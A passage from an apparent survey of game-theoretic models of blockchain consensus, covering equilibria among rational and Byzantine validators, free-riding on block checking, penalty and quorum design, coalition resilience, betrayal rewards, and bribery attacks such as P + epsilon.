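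The equilibrium with everyone following can also depend on nodes being almost certain that the attack will fail. With no cost or penalty, the break-even formula from the previous section gives a threshold of 1,111/(1,000,000 + 1,111), or about 0.1%, so a node should join the attack if it sees more than roughly one chance in 900 that the attack will succeed.

Adding honest nodes can remove the bad equilibrium. If 10 of 100 nodes are Byzantine and the number of honest nodes, c, is at least 51, the attack fails even if every rational node joins it. The only equilibrium is then for all rational nodes to follow the protocol. But this is the old assumption of an honest majority, and the game adds little once that is assumed.

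Other models have the same difficulty. Halaburda, He and Li (2021), in *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers*, study a committee whose members exchange messages and then decide whether to commit to a block. A rational node that commits earns a reward if all the other rational nodes commit and incurs a penalty if they don't. A node that does not commit gets zero. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody commits, even though sending and checking messages is free. (Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues find a similar equilibrium when voting is costly.) Equilibria with consensus exist only if the reward is large enough relative to the penalty.

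A penalty meant to discourage mistakes can discourage participation. If the penalty is four times the reward, a node that simply weighs up probabilities will commit only if it is more than 80% sure that the others will. Halaburda and colleagues also find that even a very small chance that the network is losing messages can prevent consensus. Alice has to worry about whether Bob received the message, and about whether Bob thinks she received it.

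Miners face a coordination problem too. *The blockchain folk theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2018) models miners who earn coins whose value depends on how many others work on the same branch. Besides the honest equilibrium that Budish cites, the model has equilibria in which miners abandon the longest chain together when they see a public signal, even one unrelated to the blockchain. A miner who expects everyone else to leave should leave as well, because coins earned on a deserted branch will be worthless. Miners who already hold unspent rewards on the old branch have a reason to stay, and Biais and colleagues show that this can keep both branches alive indefinitely.

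### How beliefs select the outcome

If a game has several equilibria, a modeller needs to explain where the players' beliefs come from. One approach is to let nodes learn from the past. In *On Blockchain We Cooperate*, Zhang and Tian (2022) assume that nodes copy whichever strategy has been earning more, so the starting proportions determine the outcome. With a two-thirds threshold, a committee that starts with at least two thirds of its members playing the honest strategy moves towards everyone playing it. If a third or fewer start out honest, the whole committee ends up playing the Byzantine strategy. If the honest share starts between one third and two thirds, neither group can pass a block and the committee never settles on one strategy.

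This works for routine voting, where nodes can watch thousands of earlier rounds. It seems much less useful for a large theft, which may happen only once and leave the attackers no earlier thefts to imitate.

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) derive beliefs from small differences in what players know. In their opening example, taken from Carlsson and van Damme, two people decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, while staying out pays zero. If θ is between 0 and 1 and both people know it exactly, there are two equilibria in which neither person randomises, one where both invest and one where both stay out.

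Suppose instead that each person sees θ with a small private error. Someone who sees a value below 0 stays out. Someone who sees a value just above 0 also stays out, because the other may well have seen one below 0. That gives people who see slightly higher values a reason to stay out, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, above which investing is the best choice whatever the other does. The two chains of reasoning meet at one half, where a person thinks the other is equally likely to have seen a higher or lower value and is therefore indifferent. However small the errors are, only one equilibrium remains, in which each person invests if they see a value above one half and stays out if they see one below it.

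Morris and Shin extend this to many players and derive a simple rule in which each player treats every possible proportion of others taking the risky action as equally likely and chooses the best response.

Applied to the 70-node game, this rule gives equal probability to each number of other attackers from 0 to 69. Attacking then earns about $579,000 on average and following earns about $833, so a node using the rule would attack. Following would be the better choice only if each failed attacker lost about $1.04 million, more than ten times the entire pot for an honest block. This is a rough test, not a theorem about Zhao's game, because Morris and Shin's basic result assumes that the risky action becomes more attractive as more players take it, whereas here each extra attacker beyond the fortieth shrinks everyone's share.

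Auer, Monnet and Shin (2021), in *Distributed Ledgers and the Governance of Money*, use the same method to work out how much a committee has to pay its validators. A validator who checks a transaction and votes for it spends k, and earns z only if at least a fraction τ of all validators do the same. If every level of turnout is equally likely, the chance of reaching τ is 1 − τ. Working is therefore worthwhile when (1 − τ)z ≥ k, so the reward must be at least

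z = k/(1 − τ).

If k is 1, the reward must be at least 2 for a simple majority, 3 for a two-thirds quorum and 10 for a 90% quorum. No finite reward is enough for unanimity. A higher quorum makes it harder to approve a false record, but it also makes each validator more worried that the others won't turn up. Auer and colleagues show that the reward must rise to compensate validators for this risk.

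An attacker can also try to move nodes from one equilibrium to the other by changing their beliefs. The attacker has to convince enough nodes that the rest will join, for instance with a contract that coordinates a joint attack, as in *Too Late to Slash* (2026).

### Changing the rules so that truth is the safe answer

A designer can also rewrite the game. Gans and Holden (2022), in *Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus*, replace the committee vote with a procedure for two randomly chosen nodes. Every node is assumed to have received the same transactions and put them into the same true block. The procedure works as follows:

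1. The protocol picks one node as proposer and another as confirmer. Each submits a block without seeing the other's.
2. If the blocks match, the protocol adds the block to the chain and pays the proposer a reward R.
3. If they differ, the protocol fines both nodes F, and the proposer may submit a new block.
4. If the new block matches the confirmer's original one, the protocol accepts it, pays the proposer R and refunds the confirmer. If not, it discards the proposal and starts again with two other nodes.

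Working backwards from the last step gives the equilibrium. At that step, a proposer who has just learned that the blocks differ cannot see what the confirmer sent. There are endless possible false blocks but only one true one, so the proposer's best guess is the true block. The confirmer can foresee this and so has reason to submit the true block too, since doing so never loses money and submitting a false block will probably lead to the fine. The proposer also gains nothing by lying at first, because lying and then correcting the lie earns R − F, while telling the truth at once earns R.

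Gans and Holden conclude that the true block is the only equilibrium outcome, however small the fine. A lone node that would profit from a false block still reports the truth, because an unrelated confirmer would not accept the false one.

"Only" is slightly too strong, because there is also an equilibrium in which both nodes are certain that the other will submit the same false block. The proposer would earn R and an ordinary confirmer zero, the most either can get, so neither would gain by switching. Gans and Holden argue that such coordination can't arise because nobody outside a coalition knows which false block another node would prefer. That is reasonable, but it relies on what the nodes believe. The procedure makes truth the safe answer for any node with doubts about the other, which is a large improvement on the 70-node game, where a small doubt favours attacking.

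A more serious objection is that the procedure assumes nodes start with the same true block. Ordinary consensus protocols exist largely because nodes receive transactions at different times and in different orders. Gans and Holden conjecture that their result would still hold if nodes had slightly different information, but they don't prove it for this setting. If honest nodes regularly held different blocks, the procedure would fine them for reporting those blocks truthfully.

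### An attacker with several nodes

The argument also needs the proposer and confirmer to be independent. Suppose an attacker runs a share s of the nodes and would gain θ, on top of R, from getting a false block accepted. If one of the attacker's nodes is the proposer, the confirmer belongs to the attacker too with probability of about s. Gans and Holden calculate that the attack pays when

s(R + θ) − (1 − s)F > R, or s > (R + F)/(R + θ + F).

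This has the same form as the earlier break-even formula. With R = 1 and θ = 10, the threshold is 17% of the nodes with a fine of 1 and 77% with a fine of 32. The threshold is above the usual one third whenever R + F exceeds half of θ.

The calculation overstates the share an attacker needs, because it assumes that a proposer whose lie fails loses F and does not collect R. By Gans and Holden's reasoning, that proposer would then submit the true block and still collect R. The attack therefore pays when sθ > (1 − s)F, which lowers the threshold to F/(θ + F). With a fine of 32, the threshold only falls from 77% to 76%, but with a fine of 1 it falls from 17% to 9%. The share an attacker needs approaches zero as the fine does, so the claim that an arbitrarily small fine is enough holds only for nodes acting alone.

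Hiding the roles helps because, if both nodes must submit their blocks before learning which of them is the proposer, the attacker can't lie only in the rounds when it is the proposer. Gans and Holden find that the threshold becomes the square root of the original, which raises 17% to 41% and 77% to 88%. Their calculation still leaves out the chance to correct a failed lie, so these figures are probably too high as well.

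A patient attacker can also try again after a failed round. Each failed round between an attacking node and an honest one removes both from the draw. An attacker who starts with 60 of 100 nodes therefore has 59 of 98 after one such round, and its share rises with each further one. The process ends if it draws two honest nodes, because they settle on the true block. If that never happens, the attacker eventually controls every remaining node. If the attacker starts with only 40 of 100 nodes, its share falls with each failed round.

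Larger fines could deter this, but they would have to be very large. When x attacking nodes and one honest node remain, Gans and Holden's condition for deterrence is F > (x + 1)θ. With 20 attacking nodes and θ = 10, the fine must exceed 210. They also say that a fine of 1.5θ is always enough, but they derive this using an expression for the attacker's share that comes out above 100%. They suggest raising the fine each round, but they have not worked out a schedule, and the designer would not know θ.

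For proof-of-stake chains that follow the longest-chain rule, Gans and Holden propose a similar procedure to settle forks. The protocol draws one node from each branch and asks both about any payment that appears on only one branch. If they disagree, it fines both and lets the node from the branch containing the payment decide whether it stands. This favours keeping payments, because a double spender normally wants to remove one. The attacker can get around this by inserting an earlier payment of the same coins to another of their own accounts. The procedure would keep that payment too, and the original would then fail for lack of funds.

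Gans and Holden therefore add a version that compares who owns the coins at the end of each branch and destroys the disputed coins if the two nodes cannot agree. This protects the original branch only if at least one of the two nodes is honest and can identify that branch. An attacker with 30% of the nodes, staked on both branches, would control both nodes about 9% of the time.

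## Adding the cost of checking blocks

In the games so far, a rational node broke the protocol to share in stolen money. A committee can also fail when no rational member would gain from an attack. Checking a block takes computing time, which a validator can save by voting without checking. It still collects the reward, and usually nothing goes wrong, because most blocks are valid and other validators have presumably checked them. But if every validator reasons this way, one Byzantine proposer can get an invalid block accepted.

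Models that treat running costs as negligible, such as *CoBRA* by Avarikioti and colleagues, leave out the incentive to skip checking blocks. Even if validators accepted those costs when they joined, they would still have a reason to stop checking afterwards. If rewards come to 100 either way and checking costs 20, a validator earns 80 by checking and 100 by not checking.

### The committee game

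*Rational vs Byzantine Players in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) studies a committee of n members, of whom f are Byzantine and the rest rational. The members are numbered, and each knows its own number. Member 1 proposes a block in round 1. Each member then decides whether to check the block, at cost c, and whether to send a vote for it, at cost m. If the block gets at least ν votes, the committee accepts it and the game ends. Otherwise member 2 proposes a block in round 2, and so on.

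When the committee accepts a block, each member who voted for it earns R and the others earn nothing. If the accepted block is invalid, every rational member loses κ, however it voted. This loss stands for the damage to the blockchain's reputation and to the value of its coins. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues assume that κ > R > c > m.

Byzantine members always propose invalid blocks and vote only for invalid ones. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this is the most harmful thing they can do. Messages always arrive and each proposer sends everyone the same block, so two members can't accept different blocks. The committee can still fail by accepting an invalid block or by never accepting any block.

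This example uses a committee of ten with two Byzantine members and a quorum of six. The table shows how many votes a block gets under four patterns of behaviour by the eight rational members.

| Rational members | Votes for a valid block | Votes for an invalid block | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None votes | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| All vote, none checks | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| All check, and vote only for valid blocks | 8 | 2 | No |
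| Members 1–7 check, members 8–10 vote unchecked | 8 | 5 at most | Yes, if κ and R are large enough |

The equilibrium without votes is the coordination failure described earlier. A member who voted alone would incur the cost m, and the block would still be five votes short of the quorum.

If everyone votes and nobody checks, invalid blocks pass. If one member checked an invalid block and withheld its vote, the block would still pass, with nine votes instead of ten. The member loses κ either way, so it votes to collect R. No member has a reason to be the first to check, even though five checkers would be enough to stop every invalid block.

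This equilibrium exists whenever ν is below n − f − 1, even if only one member is Byzantine. If the rational members outnumber the quorum, the same behaviour is an equilibrium in the case described earlier, where f is at least ν and the Byzantine members have enough votes on their own. In the committee of ten, the Byzantine members have only two of the six votes they need, and the rational members supply the rest.

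The protocol tells all members to check blocks. If they all did, an invalid block would get two votes, and a member who voted without checking would add only a third vote. That member could therefore save c at no risk, so universal checking is not an equilibrium.

A similar problem arises in optimistic systems, where a block stands unless somebody challenges it. In *Games in Public Announcement* (2024), a lone validator who never checks gets the same reward whether or not the party submitting blocks cheats, because nobody else can expose the fraud.

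### How unchecked votes give the others a reason to check

A rational member will check a block only if its own vote might let an invalid one through. In the last row of the table, some members vote without checking, which creates that risk. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues show that, if κ and R are large enough, there is an equilibrium in which rational members numbered up to n − ν + f + 1 check the block and the rest vote without checking.

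With ten members, two of them Byzantine, and a quorum of six, the last checker is member 7. An invalid block gets two votes from the Byzantine members and at most three from members 8 to 10, who vote blindly, for a total of at most five. If a checker also votes blindly, the block may get a sixth vote, enough for the committee to accept it. One checker's blind vote can have this effect only when both Byzantine members are among the first seven. If one of them is member 9, for example, there are only two blind voters, and an invalid block gets at most four votes from them and the Byzantine members.

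If member 1 proposes a valid block, the committee accepts it at once. If the block is invalid, the checkers reject it, and everyone learns that member 1 is Byzantine. If member 2's block fails too, both Byzantine members are known. The proposer in round 3 must then be rational, so all rational members vote without checking. In general, the committee accepts a valid block by round f + 1. In this example, the chance of settling in round 1 is 80%, and the chance of needing round 3 is about 2%.

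In round 2, one Byzantine member remains. It is not the checker, so the proposer is Byzantine with probability 1/8. If the proposer is Byzantine, a blind vote would be the sixth vote. Skipping the check therefore saves c but loses κ/8 on average, so checking is worthwhile if κ ≥ 8c. In round 1, a blind vote tips the result with probability 2/9 × 5/8, or about 14%. After allowing for the cost of a second round, checking is worthwhile there if κ ≥ 8.2c − 0.6m.

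R must also be large enough to stop a checker from doing nothing. In round 1, doing nothing saves c but forfeits R − m if the block is valid, which has probability 7/9. Taking part therefore pays if R − m is at least about 1.3c.

The paper's general formulas give slightly different figures for this committee, about 1.25c for the reward condition and almost 12c for the loss, because they include the checker among the members who might be Byzantine. The loss formula also does not account for the fact that an invalid block in round 1 shows member 1 to be Byzantine, which makes it more likely that both Byzantine members are among the first seven.

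All these conditions hold when c = 1, m = 0.1, R = 2 and κ = 12. A checker can then expect to earn about 0.68, and a member who votes blindly about 1.88. If the whole committee votes blindly, a rational member can expect to lose about 0.77. This is the worst of the three equilibria for rational members, who get zero if nobody votes.

Making members pivotal uses up the committee's safety margin. If all eight rational members checked, an invalid block would fall four votes short, so four of them would have to approve it carelessly for it to pass. In the equilibrium with three blind voters, one more can be enough, whether that member skips the check to save money or its software crashes and approves everything.

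Large committees are a bigger problem. Suppose there are 100 members, 32 of them Byzantine, and the quorum is 67. Under the formula, the first 66 members check and the other 34 vote blindly, so an invalid block gets at most 66 votes. But a checker is pivotal only if all 32 Byzantine members are among the first 66. In round 1, the chance that this is true and the proposer is also Byzantine is about one in 55 million. For checking to be worthwhile, the loss from an invalid block would have to be tens of millions of times the cost of checking. The equilibrium exists mathematically, but it seems a poor guide to how a committee this size would behave.

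### When nobody knows the number of adversaries

The later model of opportunistic players and adversaries by Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues is more realistic. Rational members know the maximum number of adversaries, f̄, but not the actual number. Proposing a block costs as much as checking one, and a proposer may decline to propose. The adversaries know who everyone is and can coordinate. They most want the committee to accept an invalid block and, failing that, to accept no block.

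This paper proves the general version of the point about universal checking. If the quorum is above f̄ + 1, the prescribed protocol is not an equilibrium, because a single blind vote cannot get an invalid block accepted. Raising the quorum doesn't help. It can make each member's vote necessary for a valid block to pass, which gives members a reason to vote but not to check.

Voting and checking need different remedies. A member has more reason to vote if it expects others to vote, but less reason to check if it expects others to check. A protocol can refund the cost of sending votes because they are visible, but it can't refund the cost of checking, because a vote cast after checking looks the same as one cast without checking. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues contrast this with a proposal for Algorand that pays only the nodes that follow the protocol, which works when others can observe whether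 a node has followed it.

They suggest two changes to the protocol. One is to tell only members numbered below a certain threshold to check blocks. This makes the equilibrium with blind voters the official rule, so members don't have to discover it themselves, but the difficulty with large committees remains.

The other is to set the quorum at f̄ + 1. If the number of adversaries is at its maximum, every rational member is then pivotal whenever the block is invalid, so all of them check. In the committee of 100, the quorum would fall from 67 to 33. If the members know that there are 32 adversaries, a loss of 68 times the cost of checking is enough to make checking worthwhile in every round, rather than a loss of tens of millions of times that cost.

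However, a quorum this low does not guarantee the overlap between voting groups that protects real committees from conflicting blocks. Two groups of 33 out of 100 need not share any members, so a proposer who sent two different blocks to different members could get both accepted. The model rules this out by allowing each proposer only one block. A designer who adopted the lower quorum would need another way to prevent conflicting blocks.

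Free riding also affects proposals. If the first f̄ rounds all fail, everyone knows that the remaining proposers are rational. Waiting is then safe, and each member would rather let somebody else do the work of building the block. In the equilibrium, nobody proposes until round n, when only one proposer is left. If f̄ is 2 in the committee of ten, two bad blocks at the start lead to seven empty rounds.

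In the paper's published 2024 version, Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues add a slashing penalty for members who voted for an invalid block that the committee accepted. Unlike κ, this penalty depends on the member's own vote, so it matters even to a member who isn't pivotal. They find that equilibria with invalid blocks still exist when slashing is limited.

In the committee of ten, with the payoffs used above, a member does better by checking if the others all vote blindly and the penalty is more than about 6.4 times the cost of checking. But once most of the others check, the committee rejects invalid blocks, nobody loses any stake, and voting blindly is safe again. To deter blind voting in that case, the penalty would also have to apply to votes for invalid blocks that the committee rejects.

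The penalty needed depends on how often invalid blocks turn up. If one block in 1,000 is invalid, a member who votes blindly risks the penalty once in 1,000 votes, so the penalty must be about 1,000 times the cost of checking. Reynouard and colleagues therefore combine fines with planted errors, and prove that this combination can restore honest checking as a stable equilibrium. If planted errors raised the frequency to one in 100, a penalty about a tenth as large would be enough.

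### Nodes that assume the worst

In the model by Halaburda and colleagues, checking costs nothing, and the obstacle is uncertainty about what Byzantine nodes will do. A rational node that commits to a block earns R if all the other rational nodes commit too. If any of them does not, it pays a penalty, here called D.

A randomly chosen leader sends a signed message to the other nodes, which forward it to one another. Each node then counts the copies it has received and decides whether to commit. Since the leader is chosen at random, a node knows the probability that the leader is Byzantine. But it assigns no probabilities to what Byzantine nodes might do, and judges each of its own choices by the worst possible outcome.

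Suppose that 20 of 100 nodes are Byzantine and that rational nodes send and forward everything. If the leader is rational, each node receives between 80 and 100 copies, depending on how many the Byzantine nodes pass on. A node that receives fewer than 80 knows that the leader is Byzantine and refuses to commit.

A normal count is not proof of a rational leader. A Byzantine leader can send the message to only some of the nodes and have its accomplices forward extra copies to one victim. The victim sees a normal count and commits, while the others see too few copies and do not, so the victim pays D. A node that assumes the worst expects this whenever the leader is Byzantine. Committing therefore pays if

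(n − f)R ≥ fD.

With 20% of the nodes Byzantine, the penalty can be at most four times the reward.

The July 2022 version of the paper by Halaburda and colleagues also has equilibria in which a rational leader deliberately contacts only some of the nodes. If it contacts half, each node expects between 40 and 50 copies, and a node that hears nothing directly from the leader has no reason to be suspicious. These equilibria require a higher reward. A node that did hear from the leader must allow for the possibility that a Byzantine leader was certain to pick it as a victim, whereas a rational leader had only a 50% chance of contacting it. In the worst case, the probability that the leader is rational then falls from 80% to 67%, so the penalty can be at most twice the reward.

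Leaving some nodes out is useful when messages can get lost. In the equilibrium where the leader contacts everyone, a node that misses its message concludes that the leader is Byzantine and refuses to commit. Since consensus requires all rational nodes to commit, one lost message can cause a failure. If the leader normally leaves some nodes out, a node that hears nothing doesn't draw that conclusion, so a lost message doesn't cause a failure. Halaburda and colleagues find that it is best for half of the nodes to hear from the leader directly, so if 80% of messages arrive, the leader should contact 62.5% of the nodes.

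A real leader probably should not do this. The result depends on every rational node having to commit, while a voting committee needs only two thirds of the votes. A validator can miss the leader's message without preventing the others from accepting the block, so contacting everyone is safer.

### Committees that copy what has paid

Zhang and Tian's learning model, in which validators copy whichever strategy has been earning more, also includes the costs of checking and voting. If 60% of validators play the honest strategy and earn 3 each, while the others play the Byzantine strategy and earn 2 each, the honest share in the next round is (0.6 × 3)/(0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2), or about 69%.

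Where the committee ends up depends on its starting point and on three ratios:

- **Reward to punishment, R/κ.** Zhang and Tian recommend raising it.
- **Cost to punishment, m/κ.** This is the cost of sending a vote relative to κ, and they recommend lowering it.
- **Pivotality, ν/n.** This is the quorum as a share of the committee. They warn that setting it too high can prevent the committee from accepting anything.

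If both groups are large enough to pass blocks by themselves, the honest strategy spreads when its initial share is above

1/2 + 1/(4R/κ − 4m/κ + 2).

Suppose the quorum is 40%, the reward is five times κ and sending a vote costs twice κ. The honest strategy then needs an initial share of more than 57%. Doubling the reward lowers this to 53%, while raising the cost of voting to three times κ increases it to 60%.

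Two groups can both reach the quorum only if the quorum is at most half of the committee. At a quorum of two thirds, the formula never applies, and only the starting proportions matter. The advice about rewards and costs therefore does not apply to the voting committees that most blockchains use, although Zhang and Tian apply it to Ethereum.

The model also leaves out free riding, or voting without checking, which is the most tempting deviation in the game of Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues. A validator whose group can pass blocks always checks them, whether it plays the honest strategy or the Byzantine one, so the cost of checking is the same under both and cancels out of the formula.

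### What the models recommend

| Change | Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues | Halaburda and colleagues | Zhang and Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher reward | Needed for checkers to take part, but blind voters collect it too | Helps | Helps if the quorum is no more than half |
| Larger loss or penalty | Helps if members are pivotal | Hurts | Hurts if the quorum is no more than half |
| Higher quorum | Fewer members check | No effect, since all rational nodes must commit | Can stop the committee from accepting anything |

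The results of all three models support paying a high reward for successful blocks. However, a higher reward does little to prevent free riding, because the protocol pays nodes that vote without checking as much as those that check. Lowering the cost of checking would help more directly, since the loss needed to motivate a node to check falls in proportion to that cost.

The models define penalties differently, which is why they seem to contradict one another. In Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues' game, every rational member loses κ when an invalid block passes, which gives pivotal members a reason to prevent it. Zhang and Tian impose κ only on members playing the honest strategy, so a larger κ makes honesty less attractive. In Halaburda and colleagues' model, the penalty D falls on a node that commits when others do not, even if the block is valid.

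A designer can avoid most of this conflict by punishing votes for invalid blocks but not votes for valid blocks that miss the quorum. The conflict over the quorum is harder to resolve. A low quorum gives members a reason to check and makes it easier to accept blocks, but a committee needs a high one to avoid accepting two conflicting blocks. At two thirds, a large committee can't rely on its members' fear of casting the deciding vote, and has to deter blind voting in some other way, such as planting errors and fining members who miss them.

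## Testing the equilibrium against coalitions and bribes

In a Nash equilibrium, no node can gain by changing its behaviour alone. That is enough to model a validator deciding whether to skip a check, but most attacks on consensus need many nodes. A modeller therefore also has to test what happens when several nodes change their behaviour together, and when someone outside the game pays them to do it.

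### Resilience and immunity

In a committee of seven validators that accepts a block with five votes, three validators can fork the chain by equivocating if the network splits the other four into two pairs, because each pair and the three attackers together have five votes. The payoffs in this example are invented. A validator that follows the protocol earns 1, a failed attacker loses a deposit of 5, and a successful attack yields 30 for the attackers to share. For now, successful attackers keep their deposits.

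| Validators equivocating | Each attacker gets | Each other validator gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 1 | −5 | 1 |
| 2 | −5 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |

"All follow" is a Nash equilibrium, because a validator who attacks alone gets −5 instead of 1. Two validators also can't gain from any joint plan, but three who attack together get 10 each.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) defines two tests that go further. A set of strategies is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can raise any member's payoff by deviating. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. A set of strategies is t-immune if no group of up to t players can lower anyone else's payoff. The committee of seven is 2-resilient but not 3-resilient. It is also 2-immune but not 3-immune, because two silent validators still leave five votes, while three could halt the chain.

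An equilibrium can pass both tests separately and still fail when rational and Byzantine validators act together. Two rational validators can achieve nothing by themselves, but they gain by joining one Byzantine validator that is ready to equivocate. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) therefore defines a (k, t)-robust equilibrium as one that is t-immune and stays k-resilient whatever the t players do. The committee of seven is (1, 1)-robust but not (2, 1)-robust.

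Abraham and colleagues count a deviation as successful even if only one member of the coalition gains. That member may have hijacked the other nodes, or may gain so much that it can pay the others to go along. Some later work uses a weaker test, under which a coalition succeeds only if all its rational members gain, so it would miss an operator who profits at the expense of its accomplices.

Changing the quorum can improve one property at the expense of the other. With seven validators, the numbers are:

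| Quorum | Equivocators needed to fork | Silent validators needed to halt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

At a quorum of seven, no coalition of six can fork the chain, but a single crash halts it. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gives a similar example with people bargaining around a table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, but a single departure hurts everyone who stays. Halpern also notes that many games have no robust equilibrium at all, so a designer may have to change the payoffs before any protocol can be robust.

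### Agreement when the attacker's preferences are known

Groce, Katz and colleagues (2012), in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, assume the coalition already exists, with one adversary directing t of the n nodes. The other nodes are honest, and messages arrive on time. The nodes have to agree on 0 or 1, and if all the honest nodes start with the same value, they must end with it. The adversary ranks three outcomes: agreement on 0, agreement on 1, and disagreement.

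If the designer knows how the adversary ranks the possible outcomes, agreement is possible even when the adversary controls all but one of the nodes. Suppose the adversary likes disagreement best and agreement on 0 least. Every node announces its value over a channel that shows everybody the same messages. If all the announcements match, the nodes adopt that value, and otherwise they adopt 0. The adversary cannot cause disagreement, and if it contradicts honest nodes that start with 1, it gets its worst outcome. Without such a channel, the nodes can use a procedure that either delivers the same message to everyone or makes every honest node abort and adopt 0.

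This protocol is only as good as the designer's knowledge. If 0 stands for an empty block and the adversary turns out to like empty blocks, one contradictory message per round gives it what it wants. Groce and colleagues find much lower limits when the designer knows less:

| What the designer knows | Nodes the adversary may control |
|---|---|
| The full ranking | All but one |
| Only that disagreement is the adversary's worst outcome | Fewer than half |
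| Only that disagreement is its favourite outcome | Fewer than a third |

A double spender belongs in the last row. It wants disagreement, and the designer can't know which of the two conflicting blocks it would prefer if the attack failed. In that case, assuming the attacker is rational does not improve on the classical bound.

Groce and colleagues also find that a protocol built from individually secure parts may not be secure. A broadcast procedure that is secure against a particular adversary when used alone may fail inside a larger protocol, because the adversary will accept an outcome it dislikes in one step to get a better result at the end.

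### Paying a colluder to betray the others

Deposits and rewards can change the adversary's preferences. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021), in *TRAP*, propose a protocol that pays members of a coalition to expose it. It works like this:

1. Every node places a deposit S.
2. The colluders equivocate and lead two groups of honest nodes to conflicting provisional decisions. Their signatures are evidence of this.
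3. Before any decision becomes final, each node sends a sealed message. Most nodes seal a confirmation of the provisional decision, but a betrayer seals the evidence.
4. The nodes open the messages. If enough colluders have betrayed the coalition, the fork fails. The protocol pays a reward B to one betrayer, drawn at random, and confiscates the deposits of the other colluders it has caught, including betrayers who lost the draw.

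The seals protect the betrayers. Without them, Byzantine colluders could watch for a betrayal and then rush to claim the reward themselves, and this threat might keep the rational colluders loyal.

Suppose the coalition has k rational and t Byzantine nodes, and let t₀ be the largest whole number below n/3. The number of betrayers needed to stop the fork is

m = ⌊(k + t − n)/2 + t₀⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If m colluders betray, each wins B with probability 1/m and otherwise loses S. Betraying is therefore better than taking a share G of the loot when

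B/m − (m − 1)S/m > G.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli set B = t₀S so that confiscated deposits cover the reward. The condition then becomes S > mG/(t₀ − m + 1).

In the committee of seven, with two rational colluders and one Byzantine, t₀ is 2 and one betrayer is enough. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli assume that Byzantine colluders give their share of the loot to the rational ones, so G is 15. The deposit must exceed 7.5, and a deposit of 8 pays for a reward of 16. In a committee of 100 with 30 rational and 15 Byzantine colluders, six betrayers are needed, and each deposit must exceed about 21% of one colluder's share.

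Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that the protocol works if

n > 3k/2 + 3t and n > 2(k + t).

The paper's example of seven nodes, with one rational and two Byzantine colluders, does not meet this condition, since 3/2 + 6 is 7.5. It would meet the condition with two rational colluders and one Byzantine colluder.

They also prove that a protocol needs some incentive of this kind to withstand both t₀ Byzantine nodes and a coalition of a third or more of the nodes. The quorum cannot exceed n − t₀, because otherwise Byzantine nodes could halt the chain by staying silent. At that quorum, a coalition of more than t₀ nodes can fork a split network, so at least m of its rational members must have a reason not to fork it.

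Setting the deposit is harder in practice, because nobody knows k and t in advance. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli suggest that each node deposit slightly more than the total loot divided by t₀. For 100 nodes, this is about 3% of the loot per node, or three times the loot across all nodes. The designer still has to estimate how much an attack could yield, which is hard if attackers can double spend repeatedly.

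### Why colluders may stay loyal

The reward works best when one betrayer is enough to stop the fork. If it takes six, a colluder who expects nobody else to betray has no reason to betray either, because the fork will succeed anyway. The payoff condition above assumes that five others betray too. So the colluders face a coordination problem, much like the voting game with its two equilibria.

*Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* (Srivastava and Gujar, 2024) proves a version of this for repeated rounds. The colluders agree to abandon the coalition for good if anyone betrays it. Forking in every round is then an equilibrium if k > 2 + t₀ − t. In the example with 100 nodes, the condition requires more than 20 rational colluders, and there are 30. In the committee of seven, it requires more than three, so the result does not apply to two colluders.

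Reynouard and colleagues find that honest checking withstands coalitions in a single round if the accuser receives part of the fine, but not necessarily in repeated play, because the other members can refuse to let a betrayer back in. For example, a reward of 16 for accusing the others is more than the 15 gained from one theft, but less than the 30 gained from two. The threat of exclusion is more plausible for small, regular gains than for double spending, which seems unlikely to be repeated because exchanges would probably stop accepting the coin.

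The equilibrium concept that Reynouard and colleagues use for their protocol doesn't cover coalitions. Each rational node maximises its worst-case payoff against the Byzantine nodes, while the other rational nodes keep their strategies fixed. This concept guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if players may randomise. With fines alone, nodes keep checking honestly only if the numbers of faulty and gain-seeking nodes change little, so the protocol also plants errors. Reynouard and colleagues also consider letting rational nodes punish one another's offences by blocking the chain, but reject the idea because Byzantine nodes could pose as offenders to trigger the punishment.

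A protocol also can't punish an attack that leaves no evidence. For example, a node that refuses to vote looks the same as one that has crashed. Srivastava and Gujar distinguish between rational nodes that gain only from forks and those that also gain from censorship or halting the chain. They conclude that no protocol can guarantee liveness if the coalition has between a third and a half of the nodes and its rational members want to halt the chain. If those members want to censor transactions, they can stay silent whenever an honest node proposes a block and leave out the unwanted transactions whenever one of their own does.

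For nodes that gain only from forks, Srivastava and Gujar propose a protocol called pRFT, in which honest nodes collect the evidence and no node has to betray another. It tolerates t < n/4 and k + t < n/2, in large part because it uses a large quorum. Since the protocol assumes fewer than n/4 Byzantine nodes, it can require votes from more than three quarters of the committee, and any two such quorums share more than half of the nodes. A coalition smaller than half therefore couldn't fork the chain even if all its members were Byzantine. It could still halt the chain, so liveness depends on the assumption that some of its members are rational and don't want to.

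### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

The colluders considered so far could share only the proceeds of the attack, but an outside briber can add their own money. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes Andrew Miller's idea for attacking SchellingCoin, a proposed system in which people vote on a fact and those in the majority earn a reward, P. The attacker promises to pay everyone who votes for the false answer slightly more than the normal reward, P + ε, but only if the true answer wins. If the false answer wins, the attacker pays nothing.

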